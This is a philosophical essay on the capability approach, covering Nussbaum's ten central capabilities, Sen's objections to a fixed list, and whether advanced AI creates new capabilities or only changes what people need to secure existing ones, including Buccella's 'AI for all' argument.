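# New capabilities proposed for life with advanced AI

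## Capabilities, functionings and how a list of them is made

The capability approach is a framework in philosophy and economics for judging how well people's lives go and how just their society is. It does this by looking at what each person is actually able to do and be, such as get enough to eat or take part in politics. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" as an alternative to measuring people's resources or satisfaction. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it, with a list of ten capabilities that she thinks every government must secure for every citizen.

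Nussbaum's list took its present wording before people had AI systems to write for them, advise them and keep them company. Writers have since proposed additions, including the ability to contribute to what a society knows, form one's own beliefs, control one's personal data, do meaningful work and have human company. Do these proposals name anything the list leaves out? Does advanced AI change which capabilities matter, or only what people need to have them and who can secure them?

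### The basic terms

A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as voting, being well nourished or being in good health. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, compares Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India, with the victim of a famine. Both lacked the functioning of being well nourished, but only Gandhi had the capability to achieve it, because he could have eaten.

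A capability has to be a real opportunity, and legal permission is often not enough to provide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there.

Resources are not enough either, because people differ in what they can do with them. A *conversion factor* is a circumstance that affects how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The standard example is a bicycle, which gives its owner mobility. How much it gives depends on personal factors, such as whether the owner learned to ride as a child or has a physical impairment that may prevent riding; social factors, such as norms against women riding; and environmental factors, such as the state of the roads. Sen adds a person's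 position relative to other people. In an example he takes from Adam Smith, the clothes a person needs "to appear in public without shame" depend on what everybody else wears, so the same capability may cost more in a rich country than in a poor one.

Measures of satisfaction fail for another reason, which is that people who expect little come to want little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of very sick people who sincerely report that their health is fine. Writers in this tradition call these lowered wants adaptive preferences, and because of them do not accept contentment as proof that nothing is missing.

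Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, divides capability into two layers. An *internal capability* is a trained or developed ability, such as skill in argument or the confidence to speak in public. A *combined capability* is that ability together with the outside conditions for using it, and this is what she says a society must secure. Many societies educate people well enough to criticise the government and then punish them for doing so, which leaves them with only the internal capability. Conversely, a citizen may have legal protection for speech but never have learned to think critically or speak in public. Nussbaum concedes that the distinction is not sharp, since people usually acquire an ability by exercising it. It still helps identify what is missing, because the first group needs freer laws and the second needs better education.

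Capabilities do not cover every aspect of freedom. Sen imagines a woman, Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to go out. She does what she wanted to do, but the order still violates her freedom. Sen calls this the process aspect of freedom, as distinct from the opportunity aspect. He holds that capabilities, being facts about a person's advantages, are not enough to judge whether a procedure is fair. A complaint about how somebody reached a decision can therefore be sound without being about a missing capability.

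### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

People could develop the capacity for any number of things, including cruelty, and including whistling a tune while standing on their heads. Nussbaum wants to know which of these capacities are so important that a life without them falls short of human dignity. She arrives at ten *central capabilities*, to which every person has a claim as a matter of dignity. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, had already printed them in almost the same words. In brief they are:

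1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sexual and reproductive matters.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: perceiving, imagining and reasoning, with an adequate education behind them.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and forming attachments, free of blighting fear and anxiety.
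6. Practical reason: working out a view of the good and reflecting critically on how to plan one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with and toward others, and being their equal in dignity.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature, with concern for them.
9. Play: laughter, games and recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: a share in political choices, and property and work on equal terms.

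Nussbaum's full text is more specific than these headings, and for four of the items the details matter.

Senses, imagination and thought is the broadest of the four. It covers using the senses, imagining, thinking and reasoning in what she calls a "truly human" way, meaning one informed by an education that includes literacy and elementary mathematics and science but is not limited to them. It covers experiencing and producing religious, literary or musical works of one's own choice, and using one's mind with guaranteed freedom of political and artistic speech and of religious exercise. It also includes having pleasant experiences and avoiding pointless pain.

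Practical reason is narrower than its name suggests. It covers reasoning about the good and about the plan of one's own life, and it includes protection for liberty of conscience and religious observance. Reasoning in general, including reasoning about matters of fact, comes under the previous heading.

Affiliation has two parts. The first is the ability to take part in social life, which includes recognising and showing concern for other human beings, engaging in various kinds of interaction, and imagining another person's situation. To protect this ability, a society must protect the institutions that support such ties, along with freedom of assembly and political speech. The second is having the social bases of self-respect and being treated as a dignified being of equal worth, which requires rules against discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, sexual orientation, caste and religion.

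Control over one's environment also has two parts, political and material. The political part is effective participation in the choices that govern one's life, with free speech and association. The material part includes property rights on an equal basis with others, "freedom from unwarranted search and seizure", and a right to *seek* employment on an equal basis, though not a right to have a job. It also already describes what work should be like. A person should be able to work "as a human being", using practical reason and entering into relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

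Nussbaum thinks that two of the ten capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, run through all the others. If people are well fed but have no say over their own health and nutrition, they are being looked after like infants, and she does not consider such a life fully compatible with dignity. A health service that ignores people's need for privacy neglects affiliation, even if its medical care is good. Many of her requirements for a society therefore concern how it provides a capability, as well as how much of it.

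Each of the ten capabilities has a *threshold*, the minimum level that a just society must secure for each person. Nussbaum leaves the exact level to each nation's constitution, courts and legislature, which should make it demanding but achievable with effort and ingenuity. In some areas the minimum is equality. Giving women half a vote would be an insult, however much they could achieve with it, but she doubts that dignity requires everyone to have the same kind of house. A surplus of one capability does not make up for a shortfall in another. If a government cannot bring people up to all ten thresholds at once, it wrongs somebody whatever it does, and it must then change the circumstances that force the choice. Her example is the Indian state of Kerala, where poor parents kept their children out of school because they needed the children's wages. The state introduced flexible school hours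 and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and according to Nussbaum the programme nearly ended illiteracy there.

Governments should secure capabilities and let people choose their functionings. This rule follows partly from the value Sen and Nussbaum both place on freedom, and partly from the variety of ways people want to live. Nussbaum cites the American Amish, who believe that it is wrong to take part in political life. They can support everyone's right to vote, but mandatory voting would violate their convictions. People can therefore support a short list of opportunities even if they would never agree on how to use them. The rule has exceptions, most obviously compulsory schooling for children.

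### Why Sen refuses a fixed list

Sen accepts lists of capabilities and has drawn up several, including the very short one behind the United Nations' Human Development Index, which he helped design to give governments a better measure to compare than national income. But he objects to theorists fixing a single, complete and final list in advance for every use. He points out that leaving a capability off such a list gives it a weight of zero in every exercise, whatever the purpose or the state of society.

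What belongs on a list depends on its purpose, so a study of famine and a charter of rights need different lists. It also depends on the state of society. At India's independence in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health and to worry little about whether everyone could communicate across the country. After the internet spread, Sen writes, web access and the freedom of general communication became very important capabilities for all Indians. People also learn through argument which capabilities matter. Feminist economists showed the importance of freedoms that earlier writers had barely noticed, such as freedom from fixed family roles, and a list closed before they wrote would have left these out. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) warned against building a "mausoleum" to one final list.

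In place of the theorist's list he puts public reasoning, by which he means open discussion with adequate information, across national borders as well as within them. He does not expect it to yield a complete ranking, and he thinks that policy can manage without one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small worked case. Four people weigh a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. They disagree about the weight, but all of them put it between 1/5 and 1/2, and so all of them must prefer one unit of literacy with two of health to two of literacy with one of health. (At a weight of *w* the first bundle is worth *w* + 2 and the second 2*w* + 1, and the first is larger whenever *w* is below 1.)

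Nussbaum answers that this may be enough for comparing countries but not for a theory of justice. If a constitution promised citizens only "freedom", nobody could say whether the country had kept the promise, since freedoms conflict. The freedom of the rich to give large sums to political campaigns reduces the worth of other people's votes, and a factory's freedom to pollute reduces its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. Sen replied, in a public discussion in 2001, that freedom is always good in itself even though people can use it badly, just as male strength is good even though men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum finds this unconvincing because some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. She seems to be right about that, but her examples show only that a theory of justice must rank freedoms. She would need a further argument to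 show that philosophers should offer one ranking to all nations.

She also argues that a claim can be justified before people accept it. If girls' education counted as an entitlement only where the nation already believed in it, justice would depend on the kind of distorted preference that Sen has long criticised. Her list is open to revision, and she expects to revise it. She keeps its items abstract so that Germany and the United States, with their different histories, can set different limits on free speech. She intends the list for political purposes only and does not base it on any metaphysical doctrine.

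The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics think Nussbaum still leaves too little to democratic deliberation. Others complain that Sen has never explained in detail how the public should select capabilities. The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, because Sen objects to a fixed list and Nussbaum's list can be revised. They disagree about what would justify a change. Sen would include a capability, for a given purpose, if it survived open public scrutiny. Nussbaum requires an argument that ties the capability to human dignity and to the entitlements already on the list, and she judges that argument by its quality, regardless of how many people it persuades.

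## What makes a proposed capability new

Sen and Nussbaum both allow a list of capabilities to change. Writers who propose an addition may be making any of three claims. They may be proposing a *new item*, a capability that nothing on the list covers. They may be offering a *specification*, a more concrete statement of an existing item, as being able to read a newspaper is a concrete form of literacy. Or they may have identified a *condition*, something that isn't itself a capability but that people need in order to have one, as they need clean water for health. The philosopher Miranda Fricker presents the ability to contribute knowledge as a new item, while Alessandra Buccella counts access to AI among the conditions of capabilities that people already need. Writers often shift between the three claims because evidence that people badly need something supports all of them, but each claim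 would give a government a different duty.

### Internet access as an example

Sen's example of web access makes a good test case, because many people now use a connection for most things on Nussbaum's list.

If being able to go online were an eleventh central capability, a government would have to bring every person up to a minimum level of it, including people who could already do everything else on the list without a connection. Good libraries and post offices would not meet this duty, because one central capability cannot make up for the lack of another. Running a cable to every house would not meet it either, because a person who cannot read would still lack the capability.

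Now suppose that going online is a specification of political participation. In a country where ministries accept comments on draft laws only through a website, being able to use that website is part of participating effectively. The government must secure this use of the internet for everyone, up to the threshold it already owes for political participation, but on this ground it doesn't owe anyone a connection for watching films. If public debate moved to another medium, the government would have to secure access to that medium instead, without any change to the list of capabilities.

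Internet access may also be a condition, as when a patient needs it to book a doctor's appointment. The government then owes the patient access to health care, which it can provide by connecting the patient to the internet or by keeping a telephone line and a reception desk open. Its duty to provide the connection is stricter when no such substitutes exist.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns draws this distinction between substitutable and non-substitutable conditions in criticizing Breena Holland, who called the environment's ecological functioning a "meta-capability" because every other capability depends on it. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, answers that an ecosystem is not an opportunity to do or be anything. She does not think this makes ecosystems less important, because human life is impossible without a minimum of what they provide, nothing can replace that minimum, and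 it may matter more than some capabilities. Similarly, if the clinic closes its telephone line and its desk, the government owes the patient a connection as strictly as it owes health care. But people who prefer to stay offline would lose their health care, which is a reason to keep the desk open.

The case of a woman who is above all ten thresholds but has no internet helps decide between the three verdicts. She sees her doctor, votes, studies, works and keeps up with her friends by other means. It is hard to say what else she is owed as a matter of justice. Internet access therefore seems to be a condition of many capabilities and, in some countries, part of the specification of a few. There may be places where nobody could now reach all ten thresholds without the internet, but that would show only how many capabilities depend on it.

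In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit use a related test to distinguish kinds of disadvantage. They start from the idea that two goods belong to different dimensions if more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. They notice that this seems to divide goods too finely, since for a connoisseur of cheese no amount of Roquefort may make up for a shortage of Brie. They reply that, for political purposes, we can group goods by how acceptable the substitutions are. For example, another cheese makes up for missing Gorgonzola better than a new pair of gloves does. If they are right, whether a proposed capability is a new item or a specification of an existing one is partly a matter of judgement, and depends on how fine a division the purpose requires.

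### Tests for admitting an item

Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, rejected a definitive list of capabilities and proposed five criteria for drawing up a list for a particular purpose. Whoever draws up the list should state it explicitly and defend it, explain and justify the method that produced it, and choose a level of abstraction that suits its purpose. For measurement or policy, they should work at more than one level of generality, starting with an ideal list and then cutting it down to what is feasible. Finally, the list should include everything important, without items that reduce to one another. This last criterion applies most directly to additions, because anyone proposing one has to show that the list has a gap and that the new item does not largely repeat an existing one.

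Even a complete and well-organised list needs a standard of importance. Nussbaum's standard is human dignity, and something can be useful and wanted by almost everybody without meeting it. She also requires that people with different views of the good life be able to agree on each item for their own reasons. This idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it an overlapping consensus in his work on how a state can be fair to citizens of different faiths and philosophies.

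These two requirements are in tension. In *Capabilities, Autonomy, and Education*, Latkovskis (2021) argues that Nussbaum cannot both give a robust account of a dignified life and keep the state neutral between all reasonable views of the good. A richer account of dignity supports more capabilities, but fewer people will share it. Nussbaum can reduce the tension by asking people to agree only on opportunities. The Amish, for example, can support a right to vote without voting themselves. But Latkovskis's objection still has force, because a hermit would have to agree that company is important enough for the state to guarantee the opportunity for it.

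Other standards of importance would produce different lists of capabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that justice requires the capabilities people need to escape oppressive relationships and function as equal citizens. Under her standard, the case for internet access would depend on what people need it for as citizens. Play, which is on Nussbaum's list, would be hard to defend.

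Nussbaum's theory consists of minimum levels, so a proposer should also be able to state a threshold. This is easy for voting, where the minimum is one equal vote, but nobody could say who falls short of something like "flourishing in a digital society". The threshold may be hard to reach, since Nussbaum (2014) describes her list as aspirational and says that it asks nations to set goals that are not at all easy to meet. However, a proposal fails if no court or legislature could tell whether anyone had reached its threshold.

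### Earlier additions

Nussbaum has made at least one large addition herself. Early versions of her list left out private property, largely because her feminist politics had persuaded her it was too controversial for a universal list. Wolff and de-Shalit recount that she changed her mind after working with poor women in India, who wanted property of their own and whose lives it could transform. Several of the people Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed, including some who had lived on a kibbutz (an Israeli collective farm), preferred her earlier view.

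Wolff and de-Shalit extended the list more systematically. They worried that philosophers have little experience of disadvantage and may overvalue intellectual activity, so they combined their own reflection with interviews. They first compared Nussbaum's ten capabilities with the lives of disadvantaged people they knew of, discussed the results with other philosophers and people working in social policy, and proposed some further categories as a result. They then held 98 in-depth interviews in Israel and England, 38 at first and 60 later, with people who provided welfare services and people who received them. They asked each person, without prompts, which functionings were most important, then showed them a card with fourteen categories to comment on and asked whether anything was missing. They revised the list after the interviews.

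The card listed Nussbaum's ten categories, three additions and a decoy called "complete independence", defined as being able to do exactly as you wish without relying on others. Wolff and de-Shalit included the decoy partly to catch people who would agree to anything. A few interviewees endorsed it enthusiastically. Others rejected it or said they valued autonomy instead, and Wolff and de-Shalit concluded that the categories of practical reason and control over one's environment already covered autonomy.

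Wolff and de-Shalit's first addition was doing good to others, which includes caring for people and showing gratitude. They mention severely disabled people who are upset that they cannot make a visitor a cup of tea, and a poor person from Ghana who described poverty as knowing good but being unable to do it. They concede that Nussbaum's items on emotions and affiliation may already contain this capability, but find it "hidden" there. By their own account, then, it is a more specific version of what was already on the list, and they gave it a separate heading for emphasis.

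The second capability that Wolff and de-Shalit added was being able to live within the law. They describe a low-paid worker who can feed and clothe his children decently only by evading tax or buying goods he knows to be stolen. They argue that the item is needed even if every other capability means being able to do something legally, because people may secure one thing by breaking an unrelated law, for example by not paying car tax so that they can afford food. An official who checked only the family's nutrition would find nothing wrong. Of their additions, this is the most plausible as a new item, although an official who asked which capabilities the family could lawfully have *together* would also discover the problem. Two lawyers among the interviewees rejected the category, saying that many people who break the law lead good lives. Wolff and de-Shalit suspect the interviews did not make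 clear that it means being able to lead a decent life without having to break the law.

Their other two additions look more like conditions. One is understanding the law well enough not to be perplexed by the legal system. The other, which they added because of what interviewees told them, is being able to communicate, including in the local language. A volunteer at a British asylum centre called language and an understanding of the culture preconditions for all other functionings, at least for newcomers. According to Wolff and de-Shalit, not knowing Hebrew was no great obstacle for immigrants in Israel in the 1950s, because most of the population had only just arrived. It became a serious disadvantage once employers and officials took Hebrew for granted. An immigrant with the same skills could then do less, because other people's expectations had changed. A technology that becomes the normal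 way of doing things can have the same effect on people who do not use it.

The interviews are useful but limited evidence. Wolff and de-Shalit chose people with special knowledge instead of a random sample and claim no statistical significance. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this reasonable for a project meant to demonstrate a method, but adds that they could have specified how they chose interviewees. Wolff and de-Shalit also had to interpret the answers. A surprising number of people did not mention nutrition, presumably because they took it for granted. Most thought that relations with other species were not very important, yet the item stayed on the list. These decisions are sensible, but they were made by the researchers, not the interviewees. The interviews seem better at revealing losses that philosophers have overlooked, as they did with language,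 than at settling what belongs on a list. Wolff and de-Shalit also had a different purpose from Nussbaum's. They wanted to identify disadvantage in rich countries, so a category could belong on their list without becoming a constitutional guarantee.

### Placing one capability beneath the others

Some writers would rather reorganise the list than lengthen it. They propose two tiers, with one foundational capability supporting the rest.

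Latkovskis makes autonomy the foundation of his theory and calls it a meta-capability. A government must first provide the conditions in which people can exercise the skills that make up autonomous judgement. It must then give them opportunities to use this judgement in six domains: health, politics, knowledge, relationships, self-expression and work. The first duty has lexical priority, so the government may not sacrifice it for the second. Latkovskis thinks this approach avoids the inconsistency he finds in Nussbaum. The state he proposes openly holds that a good life is one that people choose autonomously, but it does not push them toward particular choices, and they may decline some of the opportunities.

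Siddle (2025), in *The Case for a Foundational Capability of Participation*, instead treats participation as the foundation. By this she means the capacity to engage in dialogue with others, within social structures that let everyone take part equitably. The internal side of this capacity depends on relationships in which people develop an identity, an idea she takes from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Axel Honneth. For the external side, she draws on Nancy Fraser's work on social status. Siddle hopes that her structure will help with adaptive preferences, and she stresses that people should be involved in any evaluation of their lives. She also presents her structure as a middle way between Sen's refusal to specify capabilities and Nussbaum's detailed list.

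Much of this content is already in Nussbaum, who says that practical reason and affiliation run through all her other items, so the two-tier theories mainly change the ranking. Robeyns's complaint about Holland does not apply to them, because judging and participating are things that people do, unlike an ecosystem. But a capability does not rank above the others just because they depend on it, since people also need food and health to judge or take part in anything. Few people would accept that a government must finish securing autonomy before it spends money on hospitals. If health counts among the conditions of autonomy, the two tiers are less separate than they look.

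Wolff and de-Shalit offer a less rigid way to give some capabilities priority. In a reply to Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities*, they call a functioning *fertile* if achieving it is likely to bring benefits in other areas, and a disadvantage *corrosive* if its effects are likely to spread. Their examples of corrosive disadvantages include drug addiction and homelessness, and they speculate that having a supportive network of friends is fertile. These are claims about cause and effect, so researchers can test them, and a government can change its priorities when the facts change. If a new technology is supposed to have made a capability more important, such effects seem a better argument for giving it priority than a permanent place at the foundation.

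### How long the list should be

An obvious objection to adding capabilities is that the list could grow too long. Ten entitlements that a government may not trade against one another are already very demanding. Wolff told Berges (2006), in *Interview with Jonathan Wolff*, that a society with scarce resources is highly unlikely to bring everyone to a decently high level in every functioning, and so has to decide where spending is most urgent. Every new item adds to these conflicts. With thirty items, a government would constantly have to choose between entitlements, and knowing that something was an entitlement would no longer help it much in deciding what to do. Additions inspired by a technology may also become obsolete along with it. If a list from 1985 had included access to a fax machine, governments would now have to provide something that hardly anyone wants.

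Defenders of additions reply that people overlook losses when the headings are too general. For example, people who have to break the law to live decently risk arrest if they complain, so they have no pressure group. Wolff and de-Shalit give this as one reason to list their disadvantage separately. Studies of gender can also miss differences between women and men when they leave out some dimensions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard assessments of outcomes almost always show women as a group worse off than men, but the results are less uniform when researchers include social relations and hands-on care. Robeyns surveyed empirical studies using her own list and found women worse off on some dimensions, better off on a few and similarly placed on others, with some unclear.

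It is also hard to know in advance which details will matter. The encyclopedia's example is the choice between two brands of washing liquid, which is trivial if they are equally good but matters for health if one turns out to be harmful.

The reply shows that people sometimes need more detail than Nussbaum's headings provide, but specifications can supply it. A country can have ten constitutional entitlements with hundreds of specifications beneath them, and can revise the specifications whenever technology changes. This arrangement depends on somebody writing the specifications, and if courts and ministries have ignored a loss for years, a separate heading may be the only way to get their attention. Still, adding a heading demands more than adding a specification, so its proposers must show what a specification would miss.

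For any proposed capability, then, it is worth asking:

1. Is it a real opportunity to do or be something, or is it a resource, a fair procedure or a feature of the surroundings?
2. Would a person above all ten existing thresholds still lack it, and lose something important as a result?
3. If an existing item already covers it, do people overlook the loss because that item is so general?
4. If it is a condition, what could take its place, and what happens to people who decline it?
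5. Would a life without it fall short of dignity, and could people with different views of the good life agree on that?
6. Can anyone state a threshold for it?

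## Whether AI changes the capabilities or only what people need to have them

The philosopher Alessandra Buccella thinks AI has changed what it is to be healthy, to have friends or to look for work, and concludes that a just society must give everyone access to it. If she is right about the change, Nussbaum's list of capabilities may be out of date even where its headings still look right. Sen, writing about shirts, cars and televisions, thought such things usually change what people need in order to have a capability but leave the capability itself unchanged. The two views lead to different duties, and the difference matters most to people who would rather do without AI.

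### Buccella's argument

Buccella (2022), in *"AI for all" is a matter of social justice*, argues in two stages. The first concerns what kind of technology AI is:

- P1. Radically transformative technologies change what some capabilities are, and what people need in order to have and use them.
- P2. AI does this merely by existing.
- C1. So AI is a radically transformative technology.

The second concerns what a just society owes its members:

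- P3. A society is just if it grants every member the fundamental capabilities.
- P4. To grant a capability, it must meet the conditions for having it, for using it and for opting out of it.
- P5. To meet those conditions, it must give people practical and intellectual access to them.
- P6. One way a radically transformative technology changes a capability is by becoming one of its conditions.
- P7. To grant the capabilities that AI has radically transformed, a society must give people practical and intellectual access to AI.
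- C2. So a society in which AI has radically transformed some capabilities is just only if all its members have such access.

Buccella calls a technology radically transformative if it rearranges a whole society, as happened in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. She takes the idea from the researchers Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who distinguish such technologies from general-purpose ones such as electricity, which affect every part of life, and from ones such as nuclear weapons, which quickly transform one narrow but important part. Buccella thinks that machine learning, language models, computer vision and robotics are together radically transformative.

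She supports P2 with examples from seven of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. Machine learning helps rescuers predict disasters and evacuate people, which affects the capability of life. Hospitals use it to allocate beds and manage transplant waiting lists, and some researchers think it might change the definition of mental disorder. Text-to-speech and handwriting recognition give people with disabilities more ways to learn and express themselves. Social media and dating apps have changed what people expect of a friend or a partner.

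To explain access, Buccella imagines an alien who moves to a city where bicycles are the only means of transport. The alien has *practical access* if it can own, rent or borrow a bicycle, and *intellectual access* if it can learn what bicycles are and how they work. If the city counts riding as a fundamental capability, it must offer both free to everyone who wants them, without forcing anybody to ride or penalising those who don't. Buccella's post *AI and Social Justice* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the equivalents for AI. Practical access means having at least a computer, fast internet and some basic software, and intellectual access means having the chance to learn how AI works, how it affects society and where it goes wrong.

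Buccella contrasts her view with the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They hold that a tool can become part of its user's thinking, so a smartphone might be part of somebody's memory. Buccella objects that on this account AI only provides new ways to gain capabilities that "remain the same at their core". She claims that AI changes how we determine whether *anyone* in a society has a capability. If she is right, people who have never used AI may fall short of a standard they used to meet.

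### Weak points in the premises

C1 does not follow from P1 and P2 as they stand, because two things can share a property without being of the same kind. The inference works if P1 defines any technology that changes capabilities as radically transformative, which is roughly how Buccella defines the term elsewhere in the article. But then C1 only repeats P2, and the comparison with the industrial revolution adds nothing. A smaller problem is that P3 gives a sufficient condition for justice, while C2 needs a necessary one. Buccella can easily fix this, because Nussbaum does think that a society is unjust unless it secures all ten capabilities.

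P7 is more troublesome. According to P6, a technology can change a capability without becoming a condition for it. So even if AI has transformed health, it doesn't follow that a person needs access to AI to be healthy. Buccella has to show this need case by case, and many of the examples don't show it. For instance, a family that leaves home before a flood because of an AI forecast has benefited from AI without having any access to it.

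*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) illustrates the difference with the story of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The women who died in childbirth as a result needed somebody at the bedside who had forceps, rather than forceps of their own. Buccella accepts something like this at the end of her article, where she says that public authorities can hold the relevant knowledge and tools so that individual patients do not have to. But her conclusion is then that everybody should benefit from AI under competent public control, which is a much weaker claim than "AI for all" suggests.

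Buccella openly assumes that a disruptive enough technology can redefine capabilities. She also admits that she has no principled criterion for when AI has transformed one, and hopes that her examples will together make up for this. It is hard to see how they could, since each is compatible with the more modest claim that AI has become a good way to secure an unchanged capability. She must be applying some unstated standard, because she says that AI may not yet have completely transformed people's relations with other species.

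The three capabilities Buccella leaves out are emotions, practical reason and play. The omission doesn't affect the logic of her argument, because C2 requires only that AI has transformed some capabilities, but it makes access look like a better remedy than it may be. A person who lets a chatbot plan her life, or who becomes unhappily attached to one, already has all the access Buccella asks for. People can also lose skills by relying on a machine for them. If AI threatens practical reason in this way, a government cannot protect it just by giving people more access to AI.

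### The linen shirt

Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, tried to settle a dispute about poverty in rich countries. Surveys of York, England, that used a fixed standard found 31 per cent of the working-class population in poverty in 1936 and less than 3 per cent in 1951. The sociologist Peter Townsend and others replied that such standards were out of date because the necessities of life change as society does. Some writers went further and treated poverty as a form of inequality. Sen rejected this, since a person who can buy one Cadillac a day is not poor just because the neighbours can buy two. He argued that poverty is absolute when measured in capabilities but often relative when measured in goods.

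Sen's main example comes from Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that a day-labourer in most of Europe would by then be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. For Sen, the labourer and the Roman need the same capability, to appear in public without shame, but only the labourer needs a linen shirt for it. The labourer needs the shirt to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than other people.

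Sen adds some modern examples. If schools in Britain or Ireland assume that pupils can watch television at home, a child there without a television is worse off than a similar child in Tanzania, though both have the same need to be educated. Where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, and a family without a car may be unable to get around as it could in a poorer society. Where refrigerators are common, shops can change how they sell food in ways that make it difficult to live without one.

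Economists have applied the idea to measuring poverty. According to a post on a World Bank blog, Tony Atkinson and François Bourguignon proposed comparing poverty in rich and poor countries using two capabilities, physical survival and social inclusion, each with its own poverty line. They set the line for inclusion at a constant proportion of average income, which the post corrects because the linen shirt costs something even in the poorest country. Either way, the same two capabilities can be used for every country, while the amount of money needed to have them varies.

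Most of Buccella's examples fit Sen's account. Patients still need good diagnoses, but a good diagnosis may now require machine learning. The refrigerator is also a problem for her definition. It changed how shops sell food, and so changed what people need to be well nourished. By her definition it should count as radically transformative, but in her 2023 post she lists refrigerators among the less disruptive technologies.

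Buccella might reply that Sen's capability stays the same only because he describes it so generally. The Romans did not need to be able to dress respectably in linen. This is a fair point, and Sen allows that needs can differ between societies. But only the general description explains why the labourer wants the shirt. If fashions changed and linen became ridiculous, he would stop wanting it, and nobody would think he had lost an important capability.

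Writers who look at how people understand a capability make a better case for redefinition. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, list three effects of technology. A bicycle directly expands what its owner can do. Telemedicine works less directly, by changing medical institutions and the relationship between doctor and patient. Social media have influenced what people think affiliation is. Coeckelbergh, in *How I learned to love the robot*, likewise uses elderly care to argue that particular technologies change what the capabilities mean, so it is a mistake to treat technology as a mere instrument.

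They are probably right that people's ideas of friendship and care have changed, but it doesn't follow that what people are owed has changed in the same way. Somebody who has only ever had online friends may not miss any others. We can criticise social media for giving people poor friendships only if we have an idea of friendship that didn't come from social media. Buccella relies on such an idea when she worries that the endless matches on dating apps burn people out. Sen's account preserves a standard by which to judge the technology, which seems to me a strong reason to prefer it.

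Technology can also change *how much* of a capability people are owed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that what people can claim as a basic right depends partly on the age they live in. If AI makes better health and education much easier to provide, the right to health or education may include more. Buccella's claim that the standards for good health have shifted can plausibly be read this way. In Nussbaum's terms, the threshold rises while the capability stays the same.

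### Applying for a job

Suppose a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience applies to a firm that receives a thousand applications. A program ranks them by how closely they match the advertisement, and a recruiter reads the top fifty. Most applicants used an AI system to fit their wording to the advertisement, but the bookkeeper did not, and her application ranks too low to be read. Nussbaum's list includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others, and Buccella gives hiring as an example of a capability that AI has altered.

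On Buccella's view, seeking employment has become a different activity because it now partly consists of presenting oneself to a ranking program. The bookkeeper cannot do this unless she has a suitable AI system and knows roughly how the ranking works. On Sen's view, she still needs employers to consider her merits as seriously as anybody else's, but a plain letter is no longer enough to achieve that.

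Both views support giving her the software and the knowledge, but Sen's view makes it easier to say what she has lost. Some years ago she could get a fair hearing, and today, with the same skills, she can't. If seeking employment is now a different capability, there is no single thing she could do then but can't do now. Immigrants to Israel had a similar loss once employers began to assume that people knew Hebrew.

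Sen's view also allows more remedies. The firm could read a random sample of the applications that the program ranks low, set every applicant a short bookkeeping test, or stop using the program. Any of these might get her application considered fairly without her using AI. They may also work better than giving her access to AI, because the recruiter still reads only fifty applications. If all thousand applicants have the same software, it gives none of them an advantage, and those who can afford a better version will move ahead again. Sen discusses a similar case, in which you can enjoy an uncrowded beach only as long as other people don't know about it.

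Access helps least if the program discriminates. Buccella notes that software can detect an applicant's race, religion or sexual orientation from hints in the documents, and that this may help employers get away with discrimination. If the program marks the bookkeeper down for her foreign surname, a better-written application will not remove the injustice. She needs someone with the power to inspect the program and make the firm change it.

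*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a right of this kind, which it calls a power right and distinguishes from access to AI systems and protection from them. It would allow individuals and communities to contest, revise and even shut down the systems that shape their lives. That would help the bookkeeper more than a chatbot subscription would. However, a right to change how other people make decisions is largely a matter of fair procedure, which Sen distinguishes from opportunity, so one can support it strongly without putting it on a list of capabilities.

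### Access to AI as an entitlement

Some writers claim that people are already entitled to AI, or soon will be. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that AI is now used in education, employment, public administration and politics, so people without access to it risk exclusion from all of them. It adds that developers trained AI systems on humanity's collective knowledge, including publicly funded research, which gives citizens a claim to share in the benefits. It also warns that the energy AI consumes could damage the living conditions of later generations. If so, giving everyone access now might reduce those generations' capabilities, and a government would have a reason to prefer substitutes that use less energy.

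*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) is more cautious. It asks whether some AI models will become so essential that excluding people from them violates human rights, and suggests deriving the answer from existing rights, such as the right to information and the right to share in scientific progress. Access to AI would then be a specific form of rights people already have. The paper recommends care even with this approach, because human rights scholars have criticised the creation of new rights for its effects on existing law.

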